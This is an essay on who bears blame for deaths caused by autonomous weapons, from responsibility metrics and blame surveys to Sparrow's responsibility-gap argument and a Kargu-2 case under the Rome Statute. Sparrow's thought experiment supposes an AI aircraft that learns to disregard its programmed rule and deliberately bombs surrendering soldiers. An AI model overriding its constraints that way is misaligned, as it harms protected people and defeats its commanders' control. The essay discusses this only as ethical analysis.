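Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Suppose that a computer labels half of all tracks as hostile and the crew follows 99% of its labels, whether hostile or not. The crew's decisions have an uncertainty of 1 bit, but only about 0.08 bits remain once the labels are known, so the crew's share of the decision is about 8%. If they always followed the label, their share would be zero, even though a person pressed the button every time. Douer and Meyer therefore consider it misleading to promise a "human in the loop" without asking what that human contributes.

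However, the measure cannot distinguish blind trust from careful agreement. An expert who checked every label against separate evidence and found the machine right every time would also have a share of zero, because the formula measures what the human adds beyond the machine's own variables, not how much thought went into the decision.

The model also assumes that operators are rational, know how reliable the machine is and have the same priorities as its designers, and it ignores time. The Patriot crews had a minute, and their training had not prepared them for how often the computer might be wrong. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give a formula for how strong the evidence should be before a person working alone reports a rare event:

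β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

For the Patriot, P would be the proportion of objects that are missiles. The second bracket compares the loss from firing at an aircraft with the loss from letting a missile through. If the two losses are equal and there are 4,000 aircraft for every missile, β* is 4,000. The crew should then fire only if a missile is at least 4,000 times as likely as an aircraft to produce what they observe. A reliable alarm from the computer would supply much of that evidence, but the crew would need to know how reliable it was. Training for heavy missile attacks prepares crews for a far higher P and so a far lower threshold.

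The same paper reports two laboratory experiments that tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Participants sorted items into categories with help from classification systems of varying ability. Douer and Meyer compared the predicted human share of responsibility with the share measured from participants' choices and with how much participants felt they had contributed. The predictions correlated strongly with both. The exceptions were participants who were bad at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. The Patriot crews' training encouraged them to rely on their system too much, so the experiments are only a loose guide to what soldiers would do in a control station.

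### A launch button and four targets

The formula also works for a fire-and-forget weapon that selects its own target. Suppose an operator launches on half of all occasions, and the weapon is equally likely to choose any of four targets. The chance that it strikes nothing is then 1/2, and the chance that it strikes any particular target is 1/8. The total uncertainty is (1/2 × 1) + (4 × 1/8 × 3) = 2 bits. Someone who already knows which target the weapon would choose is unsure only whether the operator will launch, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The human share is therefore 1 bit out of 2, or one half.

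With 16 possible targets, each has a 1/32 chance, and the total uncertainty rises to (1/2 × 1) + (16 × 1/32 × 5) = 3 bits. The operator's part is still 1 bit, so the share falls to one third, even though the operator's decision is the same. The table shows more cases.

| How often the operator launches | Possible targets | Total uncertainty (bits) | Operator's part (bits) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
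| Half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Half the time | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Half the time | 16 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| One time in ten | 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 70% |
| Nine times in ten | 4 | 2.27 | 0.47 | 21% |
| Always | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

These shares don't make sense as measures of blame. An operator who launches at every opportunity has a share of zero because their behaviour is completely predictable, while one who refuses nine times in ten has a share of 70%. If the launches are reckless, the first operator deserves more blame. Adding possible targets also lowers the share, but an operator has more reason to be careful when the weapon might hit any of 16 things than when they know what it will hit.

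The operator's share also depends on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is only whether an attack takes place, the share is 100% however many targets there are. The formula includes neither the value of the targets nor what the operator knew about them, so the result would be the same for four tanks and for four buses. It measures influence over a range of possible outcomes, which is useful for comparing designs. A very low share is a warning that the operator may have too little control to be blamed fairly.

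The rest of the responsibility still belongs to someone. In the example, the machine accounts for half the uncertainty, but designers and programmers decided how it would choose among the four targets. The formula compares only the operator and the machine, so it leaves out the designers and programmers.

Douer and Meyer discuss another measure, which other researchers developed for single past events. It gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other people's actions, that would make that person's choice decisive. If two soldiers fire at the same moment and either shot would have been enough, N is 1 for each of them and each scores one half. An operator who alone launches a weapon scores 1, whether the weapon had four possible targets or 16.

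The crew that shot down the Tornado would also score 1, assuming that waiting would have saved the aircraft. So would anyone who could have prevented the shooting by repairing the aircraft's IFF before the flight. The scores can therefore add up to more than 1. This seems a better way to describe who caused a particular death, but it does not measure blame either, because the soldier whose Javelin killed a man climbing out of a cellar would also score 1.

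### Whom people blame

Psychologists and philosophers have also studied whom ordinary people hold responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's hypothetical case of an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept the answers of 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

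Participants read a story in which a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants, chosen at random, and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" for the others. All participants rated how wrong the bombing was, and how responsible the pilot and the general were, both causally and morally, on scales from 1 to 7.

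The table gives the differences in moral responsibility as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| How much more responsible the human pilot was than the AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
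| How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI pilot than the human one | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. When the pilot was an AI, they held the pilot less responsible and the general more. Americans and Germans clearly held the general responsible only in that version, whereas Japanese participants did so in both. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the versions. So people seem to have shifted blame to the general rather than reduced it overall, although Kneer and Christen could have missed a modest difference with roughly 40 to 60 people per version in each country.

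More surprisingly, American and German participants on average rated the AI system's own moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, and the Japanese average was not significantly different from the midpoint. Kneer and Christen worry that manufacturers or commanders could protect themselves by exploiting this willingness to blame machines.

Kneer and Christen cite *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) for the finding that superiors can escape punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. They consider this consistent with their own results because their participants blamed the general who sent an AI pilot less than they blamed a human pilot. But the same participants blamed that general *more* than the one who sent a human pilot, which is the closer comparison and seems to point the opposite way. The studies may differ because they used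 different tasks, or because one asked people to punish someone and the other asked for a rating. It is too early to conclude that using a machine generally protects the person who sends it.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. She coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Devitt borrows. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

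Two of Ding's other cases fit this pattern fairly well. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the organisations behind its navigation software accountable. Yet American safety investigators had concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The official report mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. However, the report formally cleared the captain, so the number of mentions is an imperfect measure of blame.

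The Patriot crews are a weaker example. The Army Research Laboratory began by investigating their alertness, in what it called the Patriot Vigilance Project. But after reviewing 20 years of the system's history, its researchers warned against putting too much blame on operators. Neither crew faced discipline. Elish has identified a real danger, but we can't tell from a handful of chosen cases how often it happens. Kneer and Christen's experiment doesn't test her claim directly either, because their AI pilot had no operator beside it. A better test for fire-and-forget weapons would describe a soldier who launches a sealed weapon on orders, and vary how much the soldier knew about it.

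Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not establish who *deserves* blame. Kneer and Christen's participants were willing to hold an AI system morally responsible, which philosophers almost universally consider a mistake. A larger sample would show more precisely how common that view is, but not whether it is correct. That depends on whether the system could understand what it was doing and answer for it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl similarly note that their own study used punishment to stand in for blame, and that people may punish for reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

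The story about General Smith also leaves out much of what a fair judgement would depend on, such as how the system had behaved in tests and what the general had learned from them, so participants had to guess these things or ignore them. Kneer and Christen acknowledge that they tested only one scenario, in three rich, industrialised democracies. Their results may help to predict how a jury or a parliament would react to a real case, or whether the public would accept a decision to punish nobody. But a survey finding that most people blamed the crew that shot down the Tornado would not show what that crew could have known in the minute before they fired.

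## Sparrow's thought experiment: an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers

Kneer and Christen took their story about General Smith from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who was asking whom people *should* blame rather than whom they do. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft whose AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the AI knows the situation and attacks deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, because the bombing would frighten other enemy troops, or because the enemy had destroyed other robots on its side. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for the AI's attack, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons.

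*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends the use of killer robots but calls this the most important argument against them.

### The argument step by step

Sparrow starts from the premise that an army can fight justly only if it is possible to hold someone morally and legally responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, he writes, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. There is also a practical reason, which is that the rules of war apply to people, so nobody can enforce them without finding out who broke them.

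Sparrow's premise allows for individual accidents for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He objects only to weapons whose nature makes such cases typical, so the case of the man who climbed out of a cellar beside a tank doesn't count against the Javelin.

Sparrow then considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine is responsible. He thinks it is fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever uses it anyway has accepted the risk. More importantly, the AI learns from experience, so it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

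One of Sparrow's footnotes weakens this step. In it, he explains that the AI need not think about revenge or fear as people do. Its "reasons" may come from a calculation that weighs goals its programmers chose, such as preserving friendly forces or damaging enemy morale. But programmers who reward damage to enemy morale and include no rule to protect soldiers who surrender would be negligent, because they can foresee that the calculation may favour killing prisoners. Sparrow's case therefore works only if the programmers included such a rule and tested it well, and the AI later learned to disregard it.

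The commander knew when ordering the mission that something could go wrong. Sparrow thinks this is enough to make the commander responsible when the weapon is an ordinary one. But orders influence what this AI does without determining it. The more the AI chooses, the less the commander controls, and at some point it is no longer fair to hold the commander responsible for the deaths.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a machine can be morally responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. An army could dock an AI's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if we would feel we had seriously wronged the AI on learning it was innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. One that did would be a person, so an army that built it to spare its soldiers' lives would still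 be risking lives that matter.

### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses the example of a child soldier to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough that its commander is not responsible for its actions, but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. A child with a rifle makes real choices, and the adults who sent the child into battle do not control those choices. But a young child does not fully understand what killing means, so it would be wrong to punish the child like an adult.

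The problem in this comparison is that a child assassin could do otherwise, and that nobody who is fully responsible makes the final choice. The problem isn't unreliability, since Sparrow notes that the child may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

Sparrow accepts that an army can hold the commanding officer responsible for whatever the AI does, and he thinks this is probably the only available solution. But the officer would then risk punishment for a bombing they could not control and were not to blame for. Using these weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

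The comparison with children also counts against Sparrow. Adults who arm children do serious wrong, and the International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of a Congolese militia leader who had recruited and used child soldiers. Sparrow could reply that this is blame for using children, which the adults would deserve even if the children never fired a shot. But if the children massacred a village, most people would blame the adults for the massacre too, even though the children made the final choice, at least if the adults could have foreseen it.

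### Why Sparrow exempts fire-and-forget weapons

Sparrow does not apply his argument to fire-and-forget weapons. He says they can work out their own path or pursue a target "to some limited extent", and thinks they raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The responsibility gap appears only when a machine acts on something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise its beliefs as it learns.

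Sparrow's position on the Harpy, which selects a particular radar but learns nothing, is less clear. He writes at one point that autonomous weapons differ from existing ones because they can choose their own targets, which the Harpy seems to do. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, accordingly takes the exemption to cover self-guided weapons only when a human selects the targets. But Sparrow's list of existing autonomous weapons includes a munition that finds enemy tanks by their sound, and he concludes that the existing ones are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. He therefore seems to draw the line at learning rather than at choosing targets. On that reading, the Harpy is exempt, and so is a version without user settings, since removing the settings does not give a weapon beliefs.

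The table shows where this places different weapons and soldiers. The entry for the Harpy is an inference, because Sparrow does not discuss it.

| | Has its own beliefs and ends, and can revise them | Could deserve punishment | Who can fairly take the blame for a wrongful death, on Sparrow's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | No | Whoever laid it or ordered its use |
| Harpy | No | No | Whoever launched it or ordered the launch |
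| Sparrow's aircraft | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Child soldier | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Adult soldier | Yes | Yes | The soldier, and sometimes others as well |

Sparrow's remarks about landmines make this exemption harder to defend. He writes that when an army uses anti-personnel mines, nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed, and it is mere accident that these particular civilians die. He considers this part of what makes mines immoral. But a mine has no beliefs to revise, so if mines violate his requirement, other weapons that don't learn, such as a Harpy with a fixed program, could violate it too.

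In *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, Leveringhaus agrees that a landmine could count as an autonomous weapon, because it needs no operator. He suggests that killer robots may differ from mines because they are cognitive systems, which gather and analyse information and decide what to do. This difference is real, but it does not answer Sparrow's complaint that, with a mine, no person made a decision about the victim.

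In another footnote, Sparrow acknowledges that people normally hold whoever used a mine responsible for all the deaths it causes, because the user could expect civilians to die and nobody else could plausibly be responsible. A soldier who mines a farmers' path never decides that a particular farmer should die. Sparrow finds this disrespectful, but the soldier can still deserve blame for the farmer's death.

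The same is true of a Harpy with no settings. Its user does not decide to attack a particular radar or the refugees beside it, but can be to blame for the refugees' deaths if they were foreseeable. So Sparrow's argument gives no reason to think that a fire-and-forget weapon creates a responsibility gap merely because its user can't configure it. It may give some reason to think that using such weapons is disrespectful to the people they kill, but the same would be true of artillery, since an officer who shells a wood rarely knows who is in it.

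### Artillery, and control over a risk

The simplest reply to Sparrow also draws on artillery. Every army knows that some shells land off target, and if one kills a farmer, the officer who ordered the barrage is responsible. A commander who sends an AI aircraft into battle accepts the same kind of risk.

Sparrow grants this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he points out that people who favour autonomous weapons call them "smart" and expect them to find the right targets more reliably than ordinary weapons do. If autonomy only made weapons harder to predict, more autonomy would give people less reason to trust them.

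This answer is unconvincing, because a machine can be hard to predict in detail and still be reliable overall. Chess programs make moves that surprise their own programmers, yet they beat every human player. Like the official who approves a hundred launches, an officer could know that an aircraft attacks the wrong people on one mission in a thousand without knowing which mission.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, develops this idea into a definition of control. A commander controls whether an outcome *x* occurs if there is an order the commander can give for which two things are true:

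- If the commander gave the order, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander did not give the order, *x* would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

The commander does not control whether the surrendering soldiers die, because the aircraft was ordered to patrol the area and attack legitimate targets, and in most similar situations it would follow that order. But if sending the aircraft creates a one-in-a-thousand risk that it attacks people who are surrendering, the commander does control that risk, which exists whenever the commander sends the aircraft and never when it stays on the ground. Himmelreich argues that control over this risk is enough to partly ground the commander's responsibility.

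The definition also works for a non-configurable weapon, since the order can simply be to launch it. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice about launching the weapon and who can avoid the risk by not deploying it, so it would not apply to a soldier who cannot refuse.

Sparrow could object that control over a risk is too easy to have. Parents control the small risk that their child will one day murder someone, because the risk exists only if they decide to have the child. Yet nobody would blame them for the murder. This is not a serious problem for Himmelreich, because he leaves the knowledge condition aside and so doesn't treat control as sufficient for blame. The parents are blameless because the risk was tiny, they had good reason to take it, and their child, as an adult, can be blamed for the murder. A commander who sends an aircraft with a known tendency to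 attack prisoners to a place where the enemy is surrendering has none of these excuses.

Himmelreich's reply therefore supports blaming a commander who knew, or should have known, that the risk was too high to justify. If the risk was low and the mission important, it supports only holding the commander answerable. Himmelreich allows that a responsible person may simply have to explain their actions and perhaps apologise.

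His example also differs from Sparrow's because his drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, whereas Sparrow's AI bombs them deliberately. This difference barely changes what the commander deserves. If tests have shown how often the aircraft attacks prisoners, the commander knows the risk, whether it comes from a poor sensor or from the AI's goals.

Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, puts more weight on knowledge. He argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deploy it when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller calls this joint responsibility, meaning that each person is responsible for their own contribution and, with the others, for the outcome.

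Miller illustrates joint responsibility with a drone crew that kills a man who is burying a bomb. A soldier on the ground spots him, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them want to kill the man only if he is burying a bomb. Nobody in Sparrow's story wants to kill surrendering soldiers, so Miller's example does not apply directly. But the people behind the aircraft may all have gone ahead despite a risk they knew about. That justifies blaming those who knew and could have objected, but not an engineer who never saw the test results. Miller also distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy.

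Miller adds that an army can make a learning weapon more predictable by stopping it from learning during a mission. He rejects the responsibility gap but would still prohibit weapons that nobody can override after launch, because he cannot see why anyone would design one without an override. Sparrow suggested some reasons in 2007. An enemy can attack the communications link, and combat may become too fast for a person to keep up.

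### Whether a weapon can be half an agent

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) rejects the idea that a machine could be partly autonomous in the way a child is. In his view, an autonomous weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it is, it deserves blame in proportion to its autonomy, like anyone else involved. It may also have rights, in which case making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong.

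If the weapon is not an agent, Robillard continues, then the people behind it are to blame to the extent that they knew or should have known what it might do and could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have known, the bombing was an accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable malfunction. He compares the weapon's software to an office of workers who follow a set of procedures, and argues that running the same procedures on a computer makes no moral difference. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), his journal article, calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them.

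This can't be true in general, because a child soldier can make a genuine decision without being fully responsible for it. But Sparrow needs to show that an AI is like a child in this respect, and he is not confident that it is. In *Robots and respect* (2016), which Himmelreich quotes, he writes only that a machine might have "sufficient agency, or a simulacrum of such" to complicate the link between the operator's intention and what happens. A child's decision may complicate the link between an adult's intention and a death because the child has a mind of their own. It is hard to see why something that only looks like a decision should have the same effect.

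Animals are a useful comparison because they act on their own but aren't moral agents. Himmelreich notes that his definition of a responsibility gap also covers harm by animals, and asks why such gaps should worry us. When a wild bear kills a hiker, few people think somebody must be to blame. But if an army released hungry bears into a village, people would blame the officer who ordered it, even though the bears chose whom to attack.

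Sparrow could say that this officer expected deaths, while the commander of a well-tested aircraft did not. That is true, but the difference then lies in what the two officers knew, not in whether the bears or the AI made a choice. Robillard's reply is strongest here. On his view, we can blame anyone who knew enough, and if no one did, there is nobody to blame. This does not settle whether someone should still have to answer for the deaths. Robillard does think people should investigate them, and worries that talk of a gap lets designers and commanders avoid examining their own part.

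### The soldier's share of the blame

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that deploying a robot is not very different from sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol, because in each case we rely on an agent we no longer directly control. The article is part of the same project as his *Fire and Forget* (2015), a defence of autonomous weapons.

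MacIntosh argues that law and morality already divide work among different people. Police officers, for example, make arrests but leave the courts to decide who is guilty. A machine would therefore need to do only one job at least as well as the fallible people who do it now. Its designers could also think through difficult cases in advance, without the pressure of battle and with colleagues checking their work. MacIntosh adds that we do not abolish the justice system just because it sometimes makes mistakes.

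Sparrow would answer that soldiers and police officers can deserve blame. If an officer shoots a prisoner, the officer is to blame, even if the police chief who carefully chose and trained that officer may be blameless. If a machine shoots the prisoner, the careful chief is still blameless and there is no officer to blame. MacIntosh therefore gives good reason to think that using reliable machines can be permissible, but not that somebody deserves blame when they fail. His comparison does support answerability, since we expect a police chief to account for a shooting no matter who fired.

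Schieman replies to Sparrow that blame in war has never belonged only to the person who does the killing. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and other soldiers from his platoon planned and carried out the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had enlisted him on a special waiver because of his criminal record. During the deployment he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his unit kept him on duty.

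Schieman concludes that Green's leaders were to blame for ignoring overwhelming evidence that he was unfit to be a soldier. Commanders who ignored similar evidence about a machine would be to blame too. This argument is convincing, but it applies only if there were warnings. Schieman also says that the leaders' blame is largely independent of Green's, so Sparrow can still ask what happens to Green's blame if a machine takes his place.

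Perhaps Green's share of the guilt no longer exists when a machine takes his place. Green deserved blame because he chose to do something terrible and could have refused. If a machine cannot understand what it is doing, then no one has done what Green did, and there is no share of guilt for somebody else to inherit. The victims' families can still reasonably expect someone to face them and explain. Schieman thinks that shared responsibility and command responsibility are enough to locate blame for wrongful killing, but this is true only when somebody failed in a duty; otherwise, they can only identify who has to explain.

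Filler puts even more weight on roles in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 book chapter. He writes that under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for her ship even if she is asleep when a negligent collision occurs, and that the Navy will relieve her of command. He argues that officers who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible in the same way, so any accountability gap exists because an institution chose to allow it or was negligent.

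This is a good argument about answerability, but it supports blame only if the captain failed in some way, for example by leaving an untrained crew on watch. Filler argues separately that commanders who use a system they cannot reliably understand are to blame because they have disregarded their duty to minimise harm. He also points out that refusing to use AI can be wrong. A commander who keeps to a familiar method when a tightly constrained AI system would probably kill fewer civilians has accepted the additional deaths.

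Filler warns against confusing a record of what a machine did with accountability for it. The aircraft's logs might show exactly how it came to attack the surrendering soldiers. They would help investigators judge the programmers and the commander, but a person would still have to make that judgment.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard propose finding a responsible person before anything goes wrong. According to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they argue that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if a person has accepted responsibility for actions that nobody could predict or intend. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit because the person hopes nothing bad will happen but agrees to take responsibility if it does. The person must accept the blame as an individual, not just on behalf of an organisation.

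Sparrow objected that punishing the commander would be unfair, and consent makes it less so. But consent, like the signature on Devitt's directive, does not give anyone control. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son's crime does not become guilty of it. An official whose only connection to the bombing is consent, such as a minister who has signed for every weapon in the arsenal, could become answerable for it but hardly blameworthy.

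A commander who both accepts responsibility and sends the aircraft deserves blame if the gamble was reckless, but would have deserved it even without accepting responsibility. If the gamble was reasonable, accepting responsibility adds only a duty to answer for what happened. Taddeo and Blanchard do not think this is enough to justify killing people. They consider the gambit permissible only for non-lethal weapons, so it does not solve Sparrow's case.

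### A reckless choice or a rare accident

Someone deserves blame for the bombing only if they took a risk that they knew, or should have known, was unjustified. If the AI often revises its goals in ways nobody can predict, sending it into battle with bombs is reckless, and anyone who knows how unpredictable it is and sends it anyway deserves blame for the results. If it hardly ever does anything terrible, sending it may be reasonable, but then massacres without a culprit will be rare. Rare cases are not enough for Sparrow's argument, because he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

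Sparrow could reply that even a careful army may be unable to tell whether a learning machine is safe, because the machine may have changed since it was tested. This argument is better than the one based on the machine's freedom to choose, and it is a good reason not to let a weapon keep learning once it is in use. But people who use the weapon knowing that their tests are out of date are knowingly taking a risk.

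None of this makes autonomous weapons acceptable. Simpson and Müller argue that responsibility is not the crucial moral question about them, and an army could use one wrongly even if everyone knew whom to blame. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

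The argument from recklessness also assumes that a person decided to send the aircraft. If another machine had built and activated it, there might be no commander whose decision we could call reckless, and we would have to look for an earlier human decision, such as starting the factory.

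## Libya, 2020: whether anyone could be prosecuted for a Kargu-2 attack

A commander who recklessly deploys a weapon may deserve blame, but a court can convict only if the crime charged covers recklessness. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), the crime of attacking civilians probably doesn't cover it. The war in Libya is a useful test case because UN investigators reported that one side had a weapon there in 2020 that could find its own targets.

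### What the UN investigators wrote

In April 2019 armed groups under the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey supplied the government with air defences, artillery and drones, and sent military advisers. In late March 2020 the government's forces went on the offensive, and by early June they had driven Haftar's forces away from Tripoli.

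One of the Turkish weapons was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target. KPBS (2021) reported that it can operate manually or autonomously and is meant to use machine learning and image processing against its targets.

The claim that these drones hunted people comes from a short passage in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel, which monitors the arms embargo on Libya for the Security Council, wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

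The Panel's statement is weaker than many readers assumed. The word "or" means that larger, remotely piloted drones could have carried out all the attacks. The remark about programming describes what the weapons could do without a data link, and the passage gives no date, place or number of deaths for any attack by a Kargu-2. The "significant casualties" in the Panel's next paragraph refers to air-defence systems that the United Arab Emirates had given Haftar, although a press article that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprinted took the casualties to be Haftar's soldiers.

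The evidence behind the passage is also hard to check. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses, social media and its own work. It asked Turkey about arms supplies but received no detailed answers.

The manufacturer, the Turkish state-owned company STM, denied the story, as Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. EurAsian Times quoted its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, as saying there was "a manual operator pressing a button". İsmail Demir, who then headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, instead defended the army's procedures, saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear system for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The drone might fly and track by itself but need a person to approve each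 attack, which would explain why people could call it both autonomous and manual.

Pressing a button does not prove much by itself, since someone also presses one to launch a Harpy. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford (2017) similarly asks whether the operator of a warship's Aegis system adds anything or is "just pressing a button" when the system picks the targets and supplies all the data.

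Nobody has established whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone autonomously in Libya. IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* notes that the Panel did not determine which mode the drone was in or whether it killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes the uncertainty about deaths. Even a proven killing might have been legal, because retreating soldiers remain lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

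### A supposed attack, and the crime it might be

Suppose that in the spring of 2020 an officer on the government's side ordered a crew to send a Kargu-2 along the coast road with no data link, and it dived into a minibus and killed a family fleeing the fighting. The Panel's passage describes no such attack.

The ICC could hear the case even though Libya has not joined the Rome Statute, because the Security Council referred the country to the Court in 2011, in the same resolution that imposed the arms embargo. The referral also covers foreigners, such as a Turkish adviser, unless they come from a state that has not joined the Statute and were taking part in an operation the Council had authorised. The Court would act only if no national court was genuinely dealing with the case.

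Prosecutors would first have to find out who launched the drone, which can be difficult even after a notorious attack. In January 2021, a year after an attack killed officer cadets in Tripoli, a Libyan army committee said it was seeking charges at the ICC and was still asking the authorities to identify the perpetrators.

The Lieber Institute describes the war as apparently non-international, meaning a government was fighting an armed group. In such a war, Article 8(2)(e)(i) of the Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the matching crime for international wars does not require anyone to die. Article 8(2)(e)(i) has the same wording, so prosecutors would need to prove that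 the officer directed the attack against civilians, but not that the attack caused the family's deaths.

That is the main difficulty with a weapon that selects its own targets. The officer chose a road and a type of vehicle, and the software selected the minibus within those limits. International courts have sometimes treated an indiscriminate attack as an attack on civilians, for example when the attackers aimed at no specific military target or took no precautions. But Bo and colleagues note that no article of the Rome Statute makes indiscriminate attack a separate crime. They also consider it unsettled whether someone who programs a weapon to attack several separate targets without human approval has aimed at a "specific military objective".

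Article 30 adds the mental element, which is intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence, this means the person wants to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Article 25 covers people who commit a crime themselves, jointly with others or through another person, and people who order it, assist it or contribute to a group that commits it. The officer in this example gave an order. If the crew believed that the drone would attack only military trucks, the officer could still have committed the crime through them, because Article 25 does not require the other person to be guilty.

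### Four officers who give the same order

The outcome depends mostly on what the officer knew and wanted. The table gives a rough judgement for four officers. The last column is for courts whose law requires only recklessness.

| The officer | Conviction at the ICC | Conviction where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wants civilians dead | Likely, if prosecutors can prove it | Likely |
| Knows that civilians will die | Fairly likely if the weapon will attack them directly, unlikely if they will die beside a military target | Likely in a direct attack, otherwise only if the law also punishes excessive civilian harm |
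| Knows that there is a risk | Unlikely | Possible, depending on how large the risk was and why the officer took it |
| Should have known of the risk | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, unless the law also punishes negligence |

An officer who wants civilians dead might send the drone to a road that only refugees are using. Bo and colleagues consider the crime to undisputedly cover this kind of intent, and the weapon's autonomy makes no difference. Prosecutors could prove intent with messages, the mission settings, or evidence that the officer ignored the limits in the weapon's manual. The ICC has convicted people of this crime before, including the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, whom it found guilty in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on civilians in the village of Bogoro.

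If the officer wants to destroy ammunition trucks but knows that civilians will die, it matters how they will die. If the drone cannot tell trucks from buses, and nearly every vehicle left on the road is a bus, the officer is practically certain that the drone will attack civilians. Bo and colleagues consider such certainty sufficient. A defence lawyer could reply that civilians were never the object of the attack, but that argument is weak if the officer knew what the drone would target.

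The officer may instead expect the drone to hit a truck and the explosion to kill the people in the next car. The attack is then directed at a military target. The Rome Statute has a separate crime of launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but this applies only to international wars, and the war in Libya was non-international. The ICC could convict only if the harm was so great that the judges concluded that civilians were the real target. Some national courts could prosecute the disproportionate attack itself. Germany's code of international crimes, for example, punishes such attacks in both kinds of war.

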